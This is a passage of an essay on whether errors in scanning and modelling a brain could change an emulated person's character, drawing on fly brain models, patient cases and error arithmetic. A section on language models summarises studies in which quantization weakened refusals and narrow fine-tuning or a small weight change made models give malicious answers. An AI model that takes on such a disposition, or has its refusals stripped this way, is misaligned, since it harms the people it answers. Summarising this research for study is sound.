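In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) changed the parameters of their whole-brain fly model. The table shows how many of the model's 164 testable predictions remained correct.

| Change | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| All synapses 30% weaker | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 88% |
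| Inhibition 50% weaker relative to excitation | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger relative to excitation | 89% |

The model tolerated these errors well, even though each shifted many synapses in the same direction. But the wiring was essential. With the real connections, activating sugar-sensing neurons always triggered the motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations.

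However, the percentages make the model look more robust than it is. Many of the predictions concern 106 cell types that the researchers activated one at a time in living flies to see whether the proboscis moved. It moved for only 14 of them, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 87 percent of them. Excluding this experiment, the unmodified model's accuracy falls from 91 to 84 percent.

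When all the synapses were 30 percent weaker, the average result was still good, but water-sensing neurons became much less able to trigger the feeding movement, even though the researchers had increased the sensory input to compensate. In an animal, this might mean a weaker urge to drink.

The most suggestive result concerns glutamate, a transmitter that can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies. The model treats it as inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, many predictions stayed the same, but bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation. The model also predicted movement far too often, and false alarms rose from 1 to 16 percent in the test of single cell types.

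One wrong assumption had removed a restraint and left much else intact. The error was not small, since about a quarter of the fly's neurons use glutamate, and a feeding reflex is very different from self-control in a person. But modellers could easily make this kind of mistake, because they cannot yet tell from a scan which glutamate connections excite and which inhibit.

Faults may also stay local in a fly brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) presents a simplified analysis in which activity divides into small, largely independent circuits, so stimulating one has little effect on the rest. If so, a serious fault in one circuit might barely change the model's overall score.

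None of Shiu's tests gave every neuron or synapse its own small error. Such independent errors would partly cancel out, so they might do less harm than shifting every synapse at once, but the model's success with uniform changes does not prove this.

### Language models

Models of the fly brain have reflexes but no character. With large language models, which are artificial networks trained on text, researchers can at least measure conduct and competence separately. They test competence with exam questions and conduct by checking whether the model refuses harmful requests.

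To save memory, developers often store a model's weights, the numbers that set its connection strengths, with reduced precision. Four-bit storage, for example, allows only 16 values per number. In *Q-resafe* (2025), Kejia Chen and colleagues found that common methods of reducing precision can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Rounding during calculations can also affect competence. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent with the number and type of processors it ran on, because these changed the rounding.

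Training can change a model's behavior more dramatically. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model gave malicious or dangerous answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, whereas the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security lesson.

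Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect in other models with a much smaller change. They replaced one matrix of weights $W$ with

$$W' = W + ab^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers set by training. If the matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, but $a$ and $b$ together contain only 10,000 numbers. Some of their models gave bad answers up to 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers remained coherent. Coherence is a low standard for competence, but the models had clearly not broken down in general.

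This is weak evidence about brains. Developers usually add a language model's restraint late, in a relatively short stage of training, so it may be easier to remove than dispositions a person has formed over decades. The models also lack hormones, neuromodulators and a body. Most importantly, training optimized the change to make the models produce bad examples, whereas a scanning error isn't optimized for any effect. Random changes of the same size would probably have affected the models' behavior much less.

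## How errors in an emulation differ from damage to a brain

The injuries, diseases and drugs covered so far all acted on living brains. An emulation's errors would have other causes, such as a microscope that can't show a receptor, software that follows the wrong branch of a neuron, or a modeller who has to guess a number. Some of these errors resemble a medical condition quite closely, but others are unlike anything doctors have seen.

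### The likely errors

The table matches each likely error with the nearest clinical condition, if there is one.

| Error in the emulation | Nearest clinical counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synapses, split neurons | Diffuse axonal injury | A head injury often bruises the brain as well |
| False synapses, merged neurons | None | Injuries remove connections and rarely add wrong ones |
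| Lost parts of the scan, filled with generic neurons | None | A stroke leaves a gap, while generic tissue would work, but not as the original did |
| Synaptic strengths wrong at random | None | No disease or drug adds a separate small error to every synapse |
| All synapses of one kind too strong or too weak | Drugs acting on one transmitter | The brain adapts to a drug, and doctors adjust the dose |
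| Wrong settings for one cell type | bvFTD | The disease kills cells, and it spreads |
| Missing neuromodulators | Parkinson's disease, for dopamine | An emulation could lack dozens of them at once |
| Wrong update rules | Dopamine agonists, which change learning from reward and punishment | The drugs also change how neurons respond from moment to moment |
| No update rules | Amnesia after damage to the hippocampus | Amnesic patients can still learn some habits and skills |
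| Time steps too long | Epilepsy, loosely | Seizures come and go, but the false synchrony would be constant |

Many of these errors arise because the scan leaves something out. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopes reveal very little about transmitters, receptors or ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of silent synapses, which lack one type of receptor and normally pass on no signal, but look the same as working synapses in an electron micrograph. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope, preserves labels for specific proteins, so it could replace some guesses with measurements.

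If part of a scan is lost, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest filling the gap with typical neurons and connections. This might keep the circuit running, but they note that differences from the typical pattern may be what makes a brain individual. The repair could therefore remove the details that made the person different from others.

An emulation may lack some of the brain's chemistry even if the scan is perfect, because a model can't include a chemical that nobody has discovered. In 2008 researchers knew of about ten major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find around 50 more transmitters. No patient lacks dozens of signalling chemicals and is otherwise well, so medical cases can't show what such a gap would do to an emulation.

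A time step that is too long can also damage learning. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of less than five milliseconds. In a model with five-millisecond steps, both neurons may fire in the same step, and the model does not record which fired first. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore recommend a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds.

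### Random and systematic error

Random error varies independently from one component to the next and so partly cancels out, while systematic error pushes many components in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up $n = 10{,}000$ equal inputs, and the modeller's estimate of each input's strength has a typical error of $\sigma = 1$ percent. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is

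$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1\%}{100} = 0.01\%.$$

If every input is 1 percent too strong, the total is also 1 percent too strong. This error in the total is a hundred times the random error, even though the individual synapses are no less accurate.

Most real errors would lie between these extremes. If the errors of any two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the total becomes

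$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

A correlation of only 0.01 between the inputs' errors raises the combined error from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent. Adding more inputs then hardly helps, because the combined error cannot fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. Errors could easily be correlated, since the same software would trace every neuron and the same formula would convert the size of every synapse into a strength.

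Even independent mistakes can add up to a systematic one. To scan a brain, technicians have to cut it into blocks, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that damage at the edges could make software mistrace long axons that cross many edges. If the software gets 99.9 percent of crossings right, it will follow 99.8 percent of axons that cross two edges, but only about 90 percent of those that cross a hundred. The emulation would lose long connections far more often than short ones. The uncinate fasciculus, which Kletenik and Filley linked to new criminal behaviour, is one of the long pathways at risk.

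### When averaging fails

Averaging reduces error only if a signal has many sources of similar importance. If one input supplies half the total, a 1 percent error in that input alone changes the total by 0.5 percent.

*Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) illustrates this with a model of the upper layers of the cortex, designed for computer chips that imitate neurons. The researchers added random errors of 50 percent to the synapses. When each pyramidal cell received its background input from a single source, some cells fell silent and others fired far too often, but the network tolerated the same errors very well when each cell had several sources.

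Some circuits have no spare cells to average out errors. In the preprint *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated fruit fly walking circuit that other researchers had already reduced to 148 neurons. Only three of these were interneurons, which connect other neurons to one another. Removing any one of the three stopped the simulated walking, and the matching neuron on the other side of the body could not replace it. A wrong value in one of these interneurons would probably do less harm than removing it, but the other 147 neurons could not average the error away.

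Random errors can also shift an average if the response is not proportional to the input. If a response grows with the square of the input, independent errors of 10 percent raise the average response by 1 percent, even though the inputs are right on average.

When opposing signals nearly cancel, an error shared by all the signals on one side can matter much more than independent errors of the same size. Suppose 5,000 excitatory inputs add up to 100 units and 5,000 inhibitory inputs add up to 99, leaving a difference of 1. Independent errors of 1 percent in each input typically change that difference by about 2 percent. If all the excitatory inputs are 1 percent too strong and the inhibitory inputs are accurate, the difference doubles.

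In a circuit with feedback, even a very small error can matter because the circuit applies it again and again. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026), another preprint, studied the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Yad and Nabila trained simple networks with the wiring of four real flies to remember a direction. The successful networks were typically wrong by no more than 1.6 degrees. When they made all the connections 1 percent stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

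Such a network can hold a direction only if its activity reproduces itself at each step without growing or fading. If a signal is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, only 37 percent of it remains after 100 steps. With the random error of 0.01 percent from the first example, the multiplier could be 0.9999, which would leave 99 percent of the signal after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 10,000. Averaging therefore delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

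Some circuits with feedback are less delicate. *Constructing precisely computing networks with biophysical spiking neurons* (2014) describes a model that adds up its input over time and works about equally well with many combinations of synaptic strength and noise. Yad and Nabila found that networks trained with random disturbances became sturdier but less precise. At one noise level, the error after weakening all connections by 5 percent fell from 67 to 25 degrees, but the error with unaltered connections rose from 0.6 to about 12 degrees. Nobody knows whether any part of human character depends on such a fine balance.

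### Wrong values and missing tissue

An emulated neuron with the wrong settings still fires, and it could do more harm than a missing one if Hebb was right about diseased tissue. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a closer comparison to this kind of error than a stroke is, because it changes signals and leaves most of the tissue intact. Its effects show that mood or self-control can change without the loss of brain cells.

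Biology also limits how far a living neuron can go wrong. For example, a living neuron can run out of transmitter or energy, but a simple model neuron has no such limits unless the modeller includes them. An emulation could therefore enter states that no patient has ever been in, and doctors' experience would not apply to those states.

After a small stroke, most of the brain still works by the right rules, but a wrong formula could affect every neuron in an emulation, so lesion volume can't be used to estimate the size of the fault. A mild error everywhere seems more likely to impair many abilities at once, as head injuries do, than to change character alone. However, drugs that reach the whole brain affect some functions more than others, and an error throughout an emulation could do the same if one system depended more than others on the wrong value.

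### Compensation

Living brains continually correct themselves. For example, a circuit of neurons keeps the eyes still by firing steadily after each eye movement. According to *A simple mechanism for balancing at the border of instability*, this requires the circuit's feedback to be accurate to between one part in 100 and one part in 2,000. The paper shows mathematically that a rule that continually adjusts the circuit makes it much less sensitive to errors.

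Experiments suggest that real brains make such adjustments. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) describes animals placed in an artificial visual scene that made their gaze seem to slip. With training, the circuit's feedback grew stronger or weaker. An emulation with fixed synapses could not retune itself this way, so an error that a living brain would correct within days might persist indefinitely.

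Sensory input can correct some errors even when synapses are fixed. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings from 15 flies and found that the compass drifted about eight times as much over 40 seconds in darkness as with a bright landmark in view. Good sensory input could likewise limit some of an emulation's errors. Drift in conscience is harder to correct than drift in sense of direction, though, because people seldom get such clear evidence that they have become less kind.

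A modeller's guess about a cell property can do more harm if the brain had compensated for the property's true value. If one type of cell was unusually excitable in the original person, other cells may have adapted to it over many years. A model that gives this type average excitability but copies the rest faithfully would keep the adaptation without the unusual excitability it compensated for. The emulated circuit could then be further from normal than either the original or an average brain.

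An emulation with working update rules could compensate for some errors, but this might not restore the original. Developers who checked only whether neurons had returned to their normal firing rates might miss any remaining differences.

### Correction and the lost original

The biggest advantage software has over an injured brain is that developers could undo its errors. Doctors cannot replace dead neurons with identical ones, but developers could correct a wrong number in an emulation, restart it from an earlier state and see whether its behavior improved. They could also switch the correction on and off as often as they liked, as doctors do with deep brain stimulation.

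To correct an error in an emulation, developers would have to know which number was wrong and what it should be. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some scanning methods produce slices that technicians can store and scan again, which would help if the first scan had missed a receptor. If nobody kept the tissue, the missing information might be impossible to recover.

Adjusting a model until its behaviour looks right corrects only some errors. Yad and Nabila moved networks they had trained with noise to other versions of the wiring, then adjusted about 30 values, one for each cell type. When the two versions came from the same fly and differed only in how researchers had filtered the connections, the adjustment reduced the median error from 45 to 8 degrees. When different software had detected the synapses in the same fly, it reduced the error only from 83 to 61 degrees.

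Changing the detection software also altered the wiring map, by an amount equal to 78 to 83 percent of the difference between the two most similar flies. This result comes from one small circuit in one fly, and one of the two detectors was fairly old. Still, it suggests that measurement error could be almost as large as the difference between two individuals, which could make it hard to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion that an individual emulation be closer to its original than to any other brain.

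An error becomes harder to correct once an emulation has learned from experience. An emulated person who spent a year with an exaggerated response to reward might have acquired new habits, friends and beliefs, and correcting the parameter would not remove them. Developers could restore a copy from before that year, but that copy would also lack everything else the person had learned since.

A patient's family can compare the person they see now with the one they knew, and an emulation's family could do the same. They would know the exact date of the upload, whereas the families of people with bvFTD often cannot say when the change began. But uploading involves a death and a new body, and each could alter how the emulation behaves and how relatives see it. If people disagreed about whether the emulation behaved as the original would have, developers could not check by putting the original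 in the same situation, because the scan destroys the original brain.

### Arguments about small errors

Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard requires errors smaller than the brain's normal noise. That standard would work well for a single moment, but character shows over thousands of occasions. Suppose a signal varies by 5 percent from one occasion to the next, and the emulation has a constant error of 1 percent. Over 10,000 independent occasions, the noise in the average falls to 0.05 percent, while the error stays at 1 percent, 20 times the noise. For character, the standard should therefore compare averages over a long period.

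In Crockett's experiment with citalopram, people on the drug wanted, on average, much more money to give a stranger a shock than people on the placebo did, but many of them still gave answers typical of the placebo group. Someone could therefore treat strangers differently than before and still seem normal.

In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) considered how to instruct a powerful AI to upload a human being. He feared that "some tiny systematic skew" in the AI's model of serotonin could turn the person into a psychopath. He also argued that checking neurons one at a time might miss such a fault, because the deviations could each be negligible but all push in the same direction.

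The arithmetic supports his general point, but the drug studies give little support to his example. Volunteers who took serotonin drugs changed modestly or not at all, and citalopram made people less willing to hurt others. But doctors prescribe these drugs at doses that proved acceptable in earlier trials, so the studies are weak evidence about larger or stranger errors. Dopamine is a better example, because some Parkinson's patients, though not most, develop compulsions when they take a dopamine agonist.

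Yudkowsky nevertheless wanted a test that used only small pieces of brain, up to about two columns of cortex, because otherwise an AI might create millions of simulated people for its tests and then delete them. Developers could partly solve the problem he identified by recording whether each error is positive or negative. For 10,000 synapses with independent 1 percent errors, chance would move the average error by only about 0.01 percent, so a shared bias of 0.1 percent would stand out. Developers would need accurate measurements of those synapses, and they would still have to find out which biases affect character.

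In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano proposed judging the model by its behaviour. A second, equally capable AI would try to tell the model from the original by comparing inputs and outputs, and the model would be adequate if the second AI found this hard. Christiano thought a powerful AI would probably detect any difference that mattered, though he expected Yudkowsky to consider this too hard to count on.

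EVR's case suggests that a distinguisher's success would depend on what it was allowed to observe. He would have passed a comparison based on intelligence tests and hypothetical dilemmas, but not one based on a year of his finances. A distinguisher also needs examples of the original's behaviour, and after a destructive scan it would have only those recorded beforehand. Christiano doubted that internal measurements would add much, but the vmPFC patients are evidence against this, because their weak skin responses to disturbing pictures revealed a deficit that might not show in conversation.

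Another argument is that forward dynamics are robust but update rules are fragile. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, while drugs, hormones and lack of sleep alter learning and emotion. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would be recognisable but changed, like someone who had taken a drug for years.

The first half of this argument relies on evidence about abilities, but EVR could think and speak very well despite his change in character. DBS can change mood and caution within seconds, too quickly for slow learning to be the cause, so forward dynamics are not reliably robust where character is concerned. The second half has better support. Dopamine agonists change how patients learn from reward, and the compulsions linked to these drugs often appear late. But the drugs also act on forward dynamics, so we cannot tell from their effects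 whether learning or forward dynamics matters more. People sometimes also cite the COMT gene, but it adds little support.

A related worry is that modellers might use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, training the missing parts to perform well. The resulting emulation might behave like the original for half a minute and then slowly diverge as it learned in ways that no human does. The fly models show that training for performance can produce incorrect parts, since some of Lappalainen's networks performed well with their motion detectors reversed. There is no direct evidence for the slow divergence, because no patient has ever had an artificial learning rule. The delayed compulsions at least show that a change in how someone responds to reward can take years to become visible.

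The patients are strong evidence that errors in an emulation could be harmful without being obvious. EVR lived for years with a changed character and a high IQ, and people with bvFTD often seem merely depressed or tactless at first. Some people expect errors to be either obvious or harmless, because small errors will either grow and soon make the emulation behave in plainly inhuman ways, or be suppressed by the brain's feedback and leave it behaving just like the original. An emulation might fail more abruptly than a living brain, but developers cannot assume that it would.

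Others accept that an emulation might be somewhat impaired but argue that a copy as good as a slightly drunk or feverish person would still be impressive and useful. This seems right for many tasks. MJ, for example, kept a demanding job despite his rages. Mahdavi and colleagues also distinguish doing a task from matching the original. They report that the reduced fly circuit kept its walking rhythm but apparently lost the ability to change pace as the stimulus changed.

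Drunkenness is a misleading comparison because it is usually easy to notice and wears off by the next day, whereas a lasting loss of scruple may not be obvious. An emulation with that fault might translate well, but it would be a poor choice for controlling money or supervising other AI systems, and it would not give the person it was copied from the survival he had hoped for.
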